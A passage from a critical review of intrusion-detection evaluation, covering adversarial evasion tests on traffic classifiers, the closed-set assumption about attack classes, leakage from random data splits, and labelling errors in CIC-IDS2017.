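*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on attacks against industrial networks, concludes that success rates in feature space systematically overestimate those that attackers could achieve. That is right when the allowed set contains everything a real attacker can send. Most tests instead use a small box around the original flow, in which each feature may move by at most a budget ε (epsilon). Researchers took this box from work on images, where a small budget keeps a picture looking the same to a person.

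Attackers have no reason to stay inside such a box. Pierazzi and colleagues find that a cap on the size of the change matters less for attacks on real objects. A password guesser whose connections last 2 seconds can hold each one open for a minute, as long as the server allows it. The guesser can also try several passwords in one connection, which turns several short flows into a single longer one, and a box around one of the original flows was not designed to represent that change.

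The same test can therefore include many records that no attacker could produce and omit changes that are within anyone's reach. The first error makes the detector look weaker than it is and the second makes it look stronger, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras set more careful limits on the attacker than most studies do. The attacker could change only 22 features, mostly about timing, and none by more than 20%. They also rejected results that broke certain rules. For example, the mean gap between packets, plus or minus the standard deviation, had to lie between the shortest and longest gaps. Under these limits the attacks succeeded up to 35.7% of the time. But the 22 features include the gaps between packets coming back from the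 victim, which the attacker can influence only indirectly, and the 20% cap excludes a guesser who waits a minute between guesses. A real attacker could therefore do better or worse than this figure, though it is useful for comparing detectors under the same rules.

### Why a failed search proves little

The usual white-box attacks follow the model's gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, moving every feature by the full budget in the direction that increases the error. This finds the exact worst case within that budget if the model's error changes linearly, but may miss it otherwise. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the many-step attack from the retraining experiment, usually does more damage, but it can stop at a point that is worse than those nearby without being the worst overall. elShehaby and Matrawy write that gradient attacks calculate the "exact, mathematically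 optimal path" across the boundary, but this claim is too strong for the three methods they use.

Random forests and boosted trees have no useful gradient for these methods to follow. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the connection lasted longer than 3 seconds. Lengthening the connection from 1.0 to 1.1 seconds changes no result, so the score stays the same and the gradient is zero. At 3 seconds the score can jump, and the gradient is undefined there. Combining hundreds of trees produces more and smaller steps, but the score is still flat between them. A gradient attack that fails on a forest therefore doesn't show how easy or hard the forest is to evade.

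Testers can attack decision trees by trying changes and watching the score, although a crude search can miss an evasion. Suppose a tree flags connections shorter than 3 seconds or longer than 5, and the attacker has a 6-second connection that they can lengthen or shorten by up to 4 seconds. A search that tries only the two extremes, 2 and 10 seconds, finds that the tree flags both and misses that a 4-second connection would pass.

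Zaro dealt with this problem in stages. One search tried only extreme values, and another also tried values just above and below the trees' thresholds. Both changed one feature at a time, so they could have missed evasions that need several changes together. Zaro therefore also turned the question into a mixed-integer program (an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers), following a 2016 method by Kantchelian and colleagues. If a solver shows that the program has no solution, no allowed change can get the flow past the detector.

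The solver examined up to 200 flows per attack family in each of five runs. At a budget of 0.2, which lets a typical feature roughly double, it proved that the random forest would catch at least 99.8% of the flows and the boosted trees 100.0%. At 0.5, which allows about a fivefold change, the lower bounds were 98.8% and 99.3%. It found 55 evasions across all runs and left 49 cases undecided.

These are real lower bounds, and they satisfy the second condition of the upper-bound argument almost completely. But they apply only to Zaro's box, in which the attacker can change 42 of the 82 features and none that describe the server's replies. Zaro suspects that the trees rely heavily on the other 40 but did not check. Zaro had no such proof for the neural detectors, and so calls their worst results the worst among the attacks tried, "not a certified bound".

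### The "no-defense" study

elShehaby and Matrawy asked whether a neural network can resist gradient attacks through its design alone. They evaluated about 2,200 configurations on a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The networks had one to five hidden layers, read between 12 and 123 features, and used one of three activation functions (the formulas that turn each unit's input into its output). The attacks were FGSM, PGD and a third method close to PGD, at several budgets. The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of altered flows whose label changed from correct to incorrect.

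On average, deeper networks and networks with more features were easier to fool, although networks with only 12 features sometimes did worse than those with 30. Attacks succeeded clearly less often against networks that used the ReLU activation function than against those that used the two alternatives. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made little difference.

The recommended design has one hidden layer, about 30 features and ReLU activations. When the attacker could change each feature by up to half a standard deviation (a budget of 0.5), the attack success rate stayed below 0.3. The rates for deep ReLU networks trained on adversarial examples exceeded 0.5 and 0.6. On unaltered traffic, the small network had an F1 of 0.995.

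These results support a modest preference for smaller networks if the threat is this kind of gradient attack. They do not show that a simple design beats adversarial training, because the networks differed in three ways at once. The small network had one layer, 30 features and no adversarial training, while the larger networks had four or five layers, all 123 features and adversarial training. A small network with adversarial training might have done better than either.

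elShehaby and Matrawy's own explanation for ReLU's advantage also weakens the argument from strong attackers to weak ones. ReLU outputs zero for any negative input, and its gradient there is zero too. They say this causes gradient masking, in which the attack loses the information it needs to find a damaging change. If so, the damaging changes may still exist and the search has merely failed to find them. An attacker who doesn't use gradients would be unaffected. elShehaby and Matrawy consider exactly that attacker, who makes blind random changes, the most practical one, and the study includes no such attack.

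Masking may not be the right explanation, since the study doesn't test it directly. Raj and colleagues' CNN also used ReLU, and PGD still cut its accuracy to 28.7%, so ReLU doesn't stop gradient attacks in general. Running a gradient-free search on the recommended network would help show whether masking is the cause.

The allowed set may also include inputs that real traffic could not produce. Some of the 123 features are yes-or-no indicators, such as those for the region of the destination address, and the study describes no rule that keeps them at yes or no, so an attack could set one to a value in between. The set also excludes attackers who change a feature by more than half a standard deviation. The reported success rates are therefore a fair way to rank networks under these attacks, but they are not an upper limit on what a less informed attacker could do with real packets.

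### The categorical robustness study

Raj and colleagues compared a CNN, a long short-term memory network (LSTM, a design for sequences) and a random forest on their device traffic. They describe the network they call a CNN as six fully connected layers. They used white-box attacks against the two neural networks. Since the forest has no gradients, they tested it on the flows they had altered to fool the CNN. The table shows accuracy over the 12 classes.

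| Test | CNN | LSTM | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| FGSM, budget 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| PGD, budget 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| PGD, budget 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

They call the forest a "false champion" and recommend CNNs for production use. In their explanation, trees split the data at sharp thresholds, which tiny changes can cross.

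A successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one, and the forest's collapse proves that the box contains many vectors the forest mislabels. It doesn't show whether real traffic could produce those vectors. Raj and colleagues first describe the changes as modest adjustments that an attacker could plausibly make, but in their limitations they write that all these attacks "will still result in broken network packet samples".

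Accuracy over 12 classes is also a poor measure of evasion. If the detector mistakes a port scan for a ping sweep, accuracy falls but the analyst still gets an alert.

Zaro's results make the general explanation about thresholds doubtful. Zaro's random forest caught essentially 100% of the flows altered to fool a neural network, even at a budget of 0.5, and the exact search found few evasions. The studies differ in their data, classes and scaling, so the budgets are not directly comparable. The most important difference may be that Zaro dropped the flow identifier and timestamp, whereas Raj and colleagues mention no rule against altering them. A forest that had learned when each attack ran might fail if the timestamps changed slightly. This is a guess, but repeating Raj and colleagues' experiment without those two features would be an easy way to test it.

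These numbers don't support the claim that white-box resistance implies black-box resistance. Raj and colleagues ran two gradient attacks and did not compute a worst case, and they concede that an attacker who adapts to feedback might do more damage. The measure they describe as certified can't show how much change a particular model tolerates, because they compute it as the average distance between flows of the same class, without using the model. Both neural networks lost most of their accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.1, which is a reason not to call any of the three models robust within this box.

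### Hidden knowledge in surrogate tests

Raj and colleagues call the forest's attacker grey-box in one passage and describe the same approach as reflecting realistic black-box scenarios in another. The attacker never sees the forest and works only with a surrogate, the CNN. But the CNN and the forest share one training set, drawn from one recording. The surrogate thus gives the attacker a great deal of information that the word "black-box" conceals:

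- the exact list of 30 features and how the exporter computes each of them;
- the averages and spreads that rescale them;
- the benign traffic of the target's own network;
- the attack examples and labels from which the target learned.

In the five-element model of Apruzzese and colleagues, this means full knowledge of the features and read access to the training data, both of which they consider hard or unrealistic to obtain. A researcher can accidentally grant both by loading the same benchmark file for the attacker and the defender.

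An attack without a surrogate can have the same flaw. In Zhang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker learns about the detector only by sending traffic and observing whether it gets through. In their experiments, however, the attacker knows which features the detector uses and can set 22 of them by editing feature vectors from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the dataset used to train the detectors. A real outsider would have to change packets and hope that an unseen exporter converted them into the intended feature values.

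Even with all this help, an attack that uses a surrogate can be weak. At a budget of 0.5, Zaro's convolutional detector still caught 75.8% of flows altered with PGD on a surrogate, against 22.0% when PGD used the detector's own gradients. For a transformer, another type of neural network, the figures were 97.4% and 82.4%. A black-box search on a smaller sample of flows lowered both detectors' scores further, so white-box PGD was not the worst case either. Doing well against a surrogate attack therefore doesn't establish how a detector would perform in the worst case. If the detector does badly, the attack may have depended on information that an outsider would lack.

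To imitate an outsider, a researcher would have to train the surrogate on traffic from another network, using features that an attacker might guess, and then pass the altered packets through the target's own exporter. Training such a surrogate is difficult for attackers too. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* notes in its related-work section that methods that avoid querying the target still need training data representative of the victim's environment. Pasikhani and colleagues partly did this by running their final test on new detectors with different features. Researchers could measure how much of an attack's success came from the shared benchmark by attacking the same target with a surrogate trained on that benchmark and with an outsider's surrogate, then comparing the success rates.

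## What does it mean to assume that all attack classes are known?

An attacker does not need to disguise traffic that the detector never learned to recognize. The evasion tests described so far leave this case out because they alter kinds of attack that appeared in training. Most ordinary evaluations also leave it out, because their training and test data contain the same kinds of attack. Both make what researchers call the closed-set assumption, that every attack class in the test also appeared in training. Whether a particular test satisfies this assumption can depend on how finely the attacks were labelled.

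### The assumption in symbols

Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026) set out the usual formal setting in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*. Each recorded flow is a pair (x, y), where x is the feature vector and y is the label, which is 0 for benign traffic and 1 to C for the known attack classes. Under the closed-set assumption, every flow the detector will ever receive has one of these C + 1 labels, and a closed-set test draws flows from the same C + 1 classes as the training data.

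Even when all attack classes are known, attacks within a class can look different. A scan that tries one port a minute and a scan that tries a thousand a second can share a label, but a detector trained on the fast one may miss the slow one.

A binary detector depends on the closed-set assumption too, although it has no list of attacks to choose from. Write y′ = 1 for an attack of any kind and y′ = 0 for benign traffic. The detector learns the probability of y′ from flows of known classes, and its users apply that probability to all traffic. This is correct only if

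P(y′ | x, y ∈ {0, ..., C}) = P(y′ | x)

Suppose the training data contain 100 flows with nearly the same record, 90 of them benign and 10 of them attacks. The detector learns that such a flow has a 10% chance of being an attack. A new kind of attack then adds another 100 flows with that record. Now 55% of the flows (110 of 200) are attacks, but the detector still gives 10%. Wilkie and colleagues write that, in practice, the probability that a flow with a given record is an attack is not the same in training and deployment.

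### Why a classifier can't answer "none of these"

Consider a neural network with three classes: benign, denial of service and scan. An intruder copies files out of the network, which is an attack of none of these kinds, and the model gives the flow scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1. A standard classifier turns its scores z into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(0)) + exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2))]

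The three exponentials are about 7.39, 1.65 and 1.11, which add up to 10.14. Dividing each by the total gives 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11. The detector labels the flow benign and raises no alert.

The 0.73 is the benign share of a total of 1 split among the three known classes, so it doesn't mean there is a 73% chance that the flow is harmless. Subtracting 10 from every score gives −8.0, −9.5 and −9.9, and softmax returns exactly the same probabilities. So even if low scores for every class were a sign that none of them fits, softmax would remove it. A random forest has a similar limit, since each tree sends the flow to one of its leaves and votes according to the training flows that ended up there.

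The detector may still catch the theft. If the scores had been reversed, it would have mislabelled the flow as a scan but still raised an alert. Training gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other, because it doesn't penalize a model for how it classifies flows unlike any in the data.

Checking for low-confidence predictions doesn't reliably catch unknown attacks. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), Valdenegro-Toro writes that most models in practical use cannot answer "I don't know". In one example from the notes, a network trained on handwritten digits gave high-confidence predictions for some pictures of clothing, even with a method designed to estimate uncertainty. Open-set recognition lets a classifier reject an input as belonging to no known class, but the rejection rule has to handle unfamiliar inputs that get high-confidence predictions.

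### Two meanings of "closed"

The similar phrase "closed world" originally described a different assumption. *Outside the Closed World*, by Sommer and Paxson, takes the phrase from a 2005 data-mining textbook by Witten and Frank, who define it as giving only positive examples and treating everything else as negative. For example, a traveller makes this assumption by concluding that a train missing from a timetable does not run. Witten and Frank thought the assumption had little practical use because in real problems one can rarely "be certain that all cases are covered".

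A detector trained only on benign traffic uses benign flows as its positive examples and treats whatever doesn't fit them as an attack. It works if the training traffic covers all normal behaviour; otherwise, it tends to raise false alarms on unfamiliar benign traffic. A "closed-set" classifier instead has a fixed list of attacks and tends to miss any that aren't on it.

| | Closed world (Witten and Frank) | Closed set |
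| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical detector | Trained on benign traffic only | Classifier trained on benign traffic and C attack classes |
| What must be complete | The examples of benign behaviour | The list of attack classes |
| Treatment of an unfamiliar flow | An attack | One of the known labels |
| Typical error | False alarm on new benign traffic | A new attack missed or misnamed |

Later papers often merge the two meanings. Wilkie and colleagues write that anomaly detectors relax the closed-world assumption, but in the textbook's sense these detectors are the ones that make it. In *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection*, Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues (2022) call detectors that learn from benign traffic "open-world", reasoning that attacks keep changing. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues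 (2026) credit Sommer and Paxson with a third meaning, that models trained on benchmark data rarely generalize to the diversity of real traffic.

The confusion matters because a reader may take "open-world" to mean that a detector copes with anything new. The formula that Wilkie and colleagues give for anomaly detectors shows what these detectors still assume:

P(x | y′ = 0, y ∈ {0, ..., C}) = P(x | y′ = 0)

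One assumption is that the benign traffic in the training data has the same distribution as benign traffic in general. A new video-call program is enough to violate it.

Classifiers also need good coverage of benign traffic. Kukiełka and Kotulski (2010), in *Adaptation of the neural network-based IDS to new attacks detection*, tested a KDD99-trained support vector machine on ten samples of newer benign traffic, such as internet telephony, streaming and network games. It raised false alarms on four of them.

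### The argument from similarity

Sommer and Paxson had a more basic objection to using machine learning to find new attacks. Learning algorithms are good at recognizing things that resemble earlier examples. A spam filter, for instance, learns from both spam and legitimate mail, then sorts new messages by which they resemble more. There are no examples of a new attack to train on, so the algorithm has to look for whatever does not resemble the examples it has. Sommer and Paxson concluded that machine learning is probably better suited to finding variants of known attacks, where developers can train on examples of the attacks along with normal traffic.

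On this view, a closed-set classifier is a sensible design as long as nobody claims that it can detect new attacks other than variants of known ones. Its coverage of new attacks therefore depends on how many of them are variants. UCI's *Intrusion Detector Learning*, the task description for the 1999 contest that produced KDD99, reports that some intrusion experts believe most new attacks are variants and that signatures of known attacks can be enough to catch them. It names no experts and gives no data. *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, the 2009 paper by Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues that introduced NSL-KDD, repeats the sentence almost word for word, also without evidence.

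"Variant" is also ambiguous. An analyst calls two attacks variants when they work in the same way, but a model can use a similarity only if it appears in the features.

### Tool, type or family?

Whether an attack counts as known depends on the labels. *UNAD+* (2026) lists 14 attack labels for CIC-IDS2017, and some are more specific than others. Hulk, GoldenEye, Slowloris and Slowhttptest are individual denial-of-service tools. Patator, a password-guessing tool, has one label for attacks on file-transfer servers and another for SSH. Heartbleed is an exploit for one software flaw, while "Port Scan" and "Botnet" are broad enough to cover many tools.

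Suppose a detector has trained on all 14. The table shows whether three later attacks would be known to it at each level.

| Later attack | Known tool? | Known type? | Known family? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another program guesses SSH passwords | No | Yes | Yes |
| Patator guesses database passwords | Yes | No | Yes |
| An intruder redirects local traffic by ARP spoofing | No | No | No |

The levels do not form a strict hierarchy, because one tool can carry out several types of attack and several tools can carry out the same type. A researcher who labels by family will call the first two attacks known, while one who labels by tool will call the first one new, though both are labelling the same packets.

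Even the line between an attack and normal traffic can be unclear. Tavallaee and colleagues repeat an earlier criticism that the DARPA exercise behind KDD99 had no exact definition of an attack. Probing, for example, may not count as an attack until the number of attempts passes some threshold. Two laboratories with different thresholds could label the same connections differently.

### New types inside old categories

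In NSL-KDD, whether all attack classes are known depends on which labels are used. The test file contains attack types that are missing from the training file, but each belongs to one of the four broad categories inherited from KDD99. The test is therefore open-set with the detailed labels but closed-set with the four categories plus benign traffic, since all five of those classes appear in training.

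*DRL-GAN* (2023) recommends the dataset as excellent for modelling unknown attacks, citing 22 attack types in the training set and 37 in the test set, but uses the common five-class labels. A five-class score includes the new types but doesn't show how well the detector performed on them.

The proportions of attack categories also differ between the training and test data. *Deteccion de intrusiones en redes mediante algoritmos de aprendizaje automatico* (2025) reports that remote-to-local attacks, which gain access from another machine, make up 0.79% of the training file and about 12.8% of the test file, partly because the test file adds new types. A lower test score can therefore result from the changed mix of categories as well as from new attacks.

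Severo, Quincozes and Dias (2026) separated known attacks from novel ones in *Jev-IDS*. They drew 2,000 flows from the test file, 874 benign and 1,126 malicious, and counted an attack as novel if its specific type was missing from the training file. This gave 826 known and 300 novel attack flows. They call this a simulated zero-day setting, though "zero-day" has a narrower meaning in security. Two of their detectors used the whole training file, one including its attack flows and the other excluding them.

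| Detector | Known types caught | Novel types caught | Benign flows flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest, trained on benign and attack flows | 76.4% | 26.3% | about 2.4% |
| Isolation forest, trained on benign flows only | 64.3% | 57.3% | about 2.1% |

The last column is calculated from the precision and recall that Severo and colleagues report. At similar false-positive rates, the random forest, which learned from attack examples, did better on the known types, while the isolation forest, which had none, did much better on the novel ones. This roughly fits the similarity argument. The choice of threshold may explain part of the gap. The random forest's overall AUROC was slightly higher than the isolation forest's (0.964 against 0.945), so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks but also raised more false alarms.

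An average detection rate over novel attack types can also hide large differences between them. Kukiełka and Kotulski trained a support vector machine and a neural network on KDD99 and reported detection rates for 17 attack types that appear only in the test data, six of which make up most of the flows.

| New attack type | Category | Test flows | Support vector machine | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
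| apache2 | Denial of service | 794 | 99.75% | 4.16% |
| mailbomb | Denial of service | 5,000 | 6.78% | 0.32% |
| saint | Probing | 736 | 96.06% | 82.2% |
| mscan | Probing | 1,053 | 94.59% | 7.50% |
| snmpguess | Remote-to-local | 2,406 | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| snmpgetattack | Remote-to-local | 7,741 | 0.25% | 0.02% |

(The original heading of the last column is "False alarm rate", but its total matches the detection rate in the text.)

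The support vector machine caught 97% of attacks of known types and 18.7% of attacks of new types. Three of the new types, mailbomb and the two SNMP attacks, make up 81% of the new flows and lower the second figure. Weighting all 17 new types equally would give an average of about 46%, but that figure is also uncertain because several types have so few flows.

Apache2 and mailbomb show that belonging to a known category didn't guarantee detection. The snmpguess attack guesses the password of a network-management service, and the KDD99 training data include password guessing against other services, yet both detectors missed nearly all of it. One possible reason, based on UCI's task description, is that remote-to-local attacks like this one usually involve a single connection and hide in the data portion of packets, so they leave little trace in connection counts. One detector caught apache2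 almost every time and the other almost never did, so whether a new attack resembles an old one depends partly on the model.

These figures don't measure how common new attacks are on real networks. The makers of the exercise chose which attacks to hold back, and NSL-KDD then gave extra weight to hard cases. Tavallaee and colleagues had 21 trained classifiers label every record, then sampled more heavily from the groups that many classifiers got wrong. They kept 585 of the 589 hardest test records but only 10,694 of the 64,468 that all 21 labelled correctly. Unfamiliar attack types were probably harder to classify, in which case this sampling increased their share. It would also have lowered the detection rate for known types.

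### What the BARS threat model assumes

Ahmad and Ahmed state the closed-set assumption more openly than most in their paper on BARS, a method for choosing features that reduce false alarms. Their threat model limits the attacker to known attack families and gives the attacker no access to the training data or the model. It also excludes poisoning and any change to packets after the attacker sends them. Finally, they assume that the attacker does not adapt, so attack traffic in deployment comes from the same family of distributions as in training.

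These restrictions are largely independent. An intruder who knows nothing about the detector can still use an attack that was absent from training, so denying the attacker information doesn't make the list of attacks complete. Ruling out adaptation is also stricter than requiring known attack families, because a flooding tool from a known family, run with new settings, could produce a traffic distribution not seen in training.

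Ahmad and Ahmed argue that an adaptive attacker would need either to compromise the model or to probe it in a detectable way. The random padding described earlier needs neither. An intruder could also record ordinary traffic on the network and imitate its averages, guessing which features the model uses. Ahmad and Ahmed argue more convincingly that imitation limits what an attack can do, because a flood has to be large, though a password guesser who is willing to wait is less constrained.

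The assumption that attacks are known also enters the choice of features. BARS gives each feature j a score that adds up how far the average of each known attack class lies from the benign average:

S(j) = |μ(1, j) − μ(0, j)| + ... + |μ(C, j) − μ(0, j)|

Here μ(c, j) is the average of feature j over class c. BARS keeps features with high scores, except those that closely duplicate one already chosen. If none of the known attacks changes the number of bytes leaving the network, that feature scores zero and BARS will probably drop it. If an intruder later steals a large file, the model will lack the one feature that would have revealed the theft, and adjusting the threshold can't restore it.

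This does not undermine the paper's main comparison, which concerns false alarms on benign flows. But the detection rates depend on which attacks exist, and the paper's results give some indication of how much. With 20 features, BARS detected 90.1% of attacks on CIC-IDS2017 at a false-positive rate of 2.6%. On NSL-KDD, with its standard test file, it detected 69.9% at 3.1%. New attack types may account for some of the difference, but Ahmad and Ahmed don't break the 69.9% down by attack type, and NSL-KDD is a deliberately hard selection.

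### Are most attacks of known families?

Ahmad and Ahmed cite no source for their premise that most "observed malicious traffic" belongs to known families. It may well be true, particularly if one counts flows, because scanners and flooding tools produce millions of them. But counting only "observed" malicious traffic can inflate the share that belongs to known families. If an organisation identifies malicious traffic by matching it against signatures, nearly everything it identifies will belong to a known family, and attacks that match no signature will be recorded as benign.

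Better evidence would require a way to find attacks that doesn't depend on recognizing their traffic. Kukiełka and Kotulski place a honeypot, a decoy machine with little legitimate use, on the network and look for intrusions in the machine's own logs. In their test, this monitor caught four new attacks that the network classifier had missed. But honeypots mostly attract attackers who aren't choosy about their victims, so they would probably undercount attacks designed for one organisation. Investigations of real break-ins could reveal some of those attacks.

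To test the assumption that all attack classes are known, a researcher could fix a list of classes on the day of training, record traffic for the following year, and relabel it once later investigations and signatures have identified the attacks in it. The researcher would then measure the share of intrusions that fall outside the list, counting incidents rather than flows and using a level of label detail chosen in advance.

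Even when most attacks are of known kinds, new kinds can make up a disproportionate share of the attacks a detector misses. Suppose 95 of every 100 intrusions are of known kinds, and a detector catches 90% of those but only 26% of the rest, about the rate at which Severo and colleagues' random forest caught novel types. On average, it would miss 9.5 known intrusions and 3.7 new ones. New kinds would therefore account for 28% of missed intrusions, despite being only 5% of all intrusions.

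## How much do scores on known attacks depend on how the data are split?

A test that uses only known kinds of attack can still be too easy. Researchers usually shuffle all the flows in a dataset and set aside 20% to 30% of them for testing. A run, meaning a single launch of an attack tool, can produce thousands of flows, and shuffling scatters them across both the training and the test data. The detector then only has to recognize more flows from runs it was trained on.

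### One run, thousands of near-copies

On one day in July 2017, the makers of CIC-IDS2017 used the tool Patator to guess passwords on an SSH server. A corrected copy of the dataset has 2,980 flows from that run. A random 70/30 split puts about 2,090 of them in the training data and 890 in the test data, so the detector is tested on flows from the same tool and day as those it was trained on. The tool's settings may well have been the same too. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, found no record of whether the makers ever varied their tools' settings, and warn that a detector trained on one configuration may not recognize another.

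A random split gives a fair estimate when the examples are independent. Goldschmidt and Chudá explain that examples in network data tend not to be. They also note that many datasets have no official split, so researchers make their own. El Mahdaouy and colleagues list random splitting among the practices that inflate published scores. This problem is called leakage, where information about the test data gets into training.

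Flows from the same run can even be identical. Corrected releases of CIC-IDS2017 contain at least 159,000 port-scan flows, but only 7,695 remained after Zaro removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels. If a record occurs ten times and a random 70% of flows go into training, the chance that a given test copy has no duplicate in the training data is 0.3 to the ninth power, or about 1 in 50,000. A detector can therefore score well on such flows just by memorizing the training data.

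Removing duplicates leaves near-copies in the data. Zaro's cleaning apparently removed none of the 95,144 flows from a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, a flood of traffic sent from many machines, even though all the flows came from one day's run.

A random split therefore measures how well a system detects an attacker who returns to the same network and repeats a run that the defenders have already recorded. Some attackers may do roughly that, but the phrase "known attacks" suggests a much broader threat.

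### Holding out whole runs

Campos first reproduced the usual results. On CIC-IDS2017, a random forest with default settings and a shuffled 70/30 split reached a binary F1 of 0.997, the same score Elmrabit and colleagues had reported. Campos then kept each run whole, training the detector on all runs but one, testing it on the remaining run, and repeating this for each run in turn. This method, called experiment-wise leave-one-out cross-validation, comes from research on predicting operating-system failures.

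The table gives the best scores with whole runs held out. Campos tried random forests and XGBoost, each at four tree depths.

| Dataset | Best binary F1 | Best multiclass F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIC-IDS2017, original | 0.596 | 0.506 |
| CIC-IDS2017, corrected | 0.949 | 0.896 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, original | 0.767 | 0.288 |

The best binary detector on the original CIC-IDS2017 caught 47% of attack flows, with a false-positive rate of about 3% (calculated from the reported metrics). On the corrected release, the best detector caught 91%, with a false-positive rate below 0.5%.

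Results differed on the fourth dataset, UNSW-NB15. With whole runs held out, the random forest had a balanced accuracy of 99.3% when it only separated attacks from benign traffic, and 38.2% when it also had to name the attack. For XGBoost the figures were 96.9% and 25.4%. All four figures come from the strict split, so the gap between the two tasks shows how hard it is to name the attacks and doesn't measure leakage. For instance, many denial-of-service flows were labelled "Exploits", which would still raise an alert. Balanced accuracy also gives the 174 worm flows as much weight as the 215,481 "Generic" flows. When Campos weighted the classes by size, the random forest's recall was 80.5%.

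The binary score on UNSW-NB15 may have stayed high because the split did little to keep similar traffic apart. Campos lists exactly four runs for every class, including benign traffic, so the runs look more like four portions of a recording than four separate launches of each attack. If the same traffic generator produced similar attacks in all four portions, near-copies would remain in both the training and test sets.

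The fall from 0.997 to 0.596 on CIC-IDS2017 also has more than one cause. For the strict test, Campos also limited the depth of the trees and discarded some benign training traffic to balance the classes. The 0.596 is XGBoost's score, and the random forest itself reached only 0.519 under the strict split. These differences seem unlikely to explain a drop of 0.4, but they make its exact size uncertain. A cleaner experiment would run the same models with the same settings under both splits.

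Keeping runs apart also doesn't remove a shortcut that all the runs share. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the multiclass detector recognized cross-site scripting (XSS), an attack that plants malicious code in a web page, surprisingly well. Analysts usually recognize XSS by the text it sends, which flow records leave out. Campos suspects that the detector learned a quirk of timing or size in how the dataset's makers staged the attack. If so, the detector would probably miss XSS carried out with another tool.

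Some of the low multiclass scores reflect the detector's design. Campos also trained separate detectors for single attack types, which raised DDoS recall on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 from 0.2% to 68.4%, but only half of the DDoS detector's alerts were correct.

### Attacks that ran only once

A researcher can hold out a run of a known attack only if the attack ran at least twice. Otherwise the training data contain no example of it, and the test breaks the closed-set assumption. Most attacks in CIC-IDS2017 ran once, so Campos merged several classes:

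- Hulk, GoldenEye, Slowloris, Slowhttptest and the Heartbleed exploit became one denial-of-service class, with each tool counted as a run.
- Password guessing against SSH and against file-transfer servers became one Patator class.
- Port scans joined "Infiltration", which covers an intruder's activity on a machine that is already under their control.

Because the classes were merged, every label in the held-out runs also appeared in training, but the runs contained tools or targets that the detector had never trained on. Hulk accounts for more than 90% of the denial-of-service flows. When Campos held it out, the detector was tested on a fast flood after training mostly on GoldenEye and on slow attacks that hold connections open. For password guessing, the detector was trained on attacks against one service and tested on attacks against another, and the multiclass model labelled only 0.5%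 of the test attack flows correctly.

Campos calls this a conservative test of generalization within an attack category, and argues that different tools produce similar flow statistics. If the statistics were that similar, holding one tool out of training would barely lower the scores. Engelen and colleagues found that their random forest learned to recognize Slowhttptest by the gaps between its packets, which wouldn't help much in detecting a flood. The test is useful, but it measures whether a detector can recognize a new tool from a known family, which is harder than recognizing a second run of the same tool.

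Campos excluded some of the remaining single-run classes from the multiclass test but doesn't say whether the binary test included them. The published precision, recall and balanced accuracy together determine the ratio of attack flows to benign flows, which is 0.244 for one of the random forests. The ratio is 0.245 in the whole dataset and would be 0.187 without the single-run classes, so the binary test evidently included them. Their flows, nearly all DDoS, make up 24% of the attack flows. The detector had no training examples of their class, so for those flows the study was in effect testing detection of a missing attack class.

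The multiclass results have a similar problem. Campos reports that the model still performed poorly on XSS and SQL injection (inserting database commands through a web form) in the corrected release, where each attack ran once. When either attack was held out, the classifier had no label for it, so the poor results are not evidence of how hard those attacks are to detect.

Public datasets rarely record where one run ends and the next begins, so Campos had to approximate some runs by calendar day. An attack that continued past midnight would count as two runs and leak across the split. Holding out a day can also remove that day's benign traffic from training, and the score then depends partly on how well the detector handles benign traffic from a new day. Runs on different days still share a laboratory, machines and often scripts.

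Papers often merge or drop classes, and they do it in different ways. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (Holland, Mittal and colleagues, 2022) compared the class counts in five papers that used CIC-IDS2017 and found that all five differed from each other and from the original dataset. One paper kept only benign traffic, four denial-of-service tools and Heartbleed. Another merged the denial-of-service tools and cut them to 8,000 flows. Scores from these two papers can't be compared, even if both used the same split.

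### Errors in CIC-IDS2017

Engelen and colleagues traced the dataset from packets to labels and found errors at almost every step. The first is in the exporter, CICFlowMeter. A TCP connection normally closes after each side has sent a packet marked FIN, but CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN and recorded the few packets that followed as a separate flow. These leftover flows, which Engelen and colleagues call "TCP appendices", make up 25.9% of the dataset and carry the label of the connection they came from.

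An appendix contains no attack, but a random forest can still learn to label it. Engelen and colleagues found that their model distinguished the appendices of different attacks by details such as header length, which depend on the tool that made the connection. Splitting the data randomly raises the model's score, because the test data then contain appendices from the same tools.

The labels are also flawed because they count any flow between an attacker and a victim during the attack period as an attack, whether or not it did anything. In the botnet recording, for example, two out of three connections from infected machines failed because the botnet's control server refused them. The random forest learned to recognize botnet traffic partly by the packets that signal a refused connection.

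Engelen and colleagues relabelled such flows as "attempted". This relabelling and the repair of the flows together cut the botnet class from 1,956 flows to 738 and web password guessing from 1,507 to 151. They also found that the makers had run a faulty version of Hulk, which signalled the server to close the connections that the attack was supposed to keep open.

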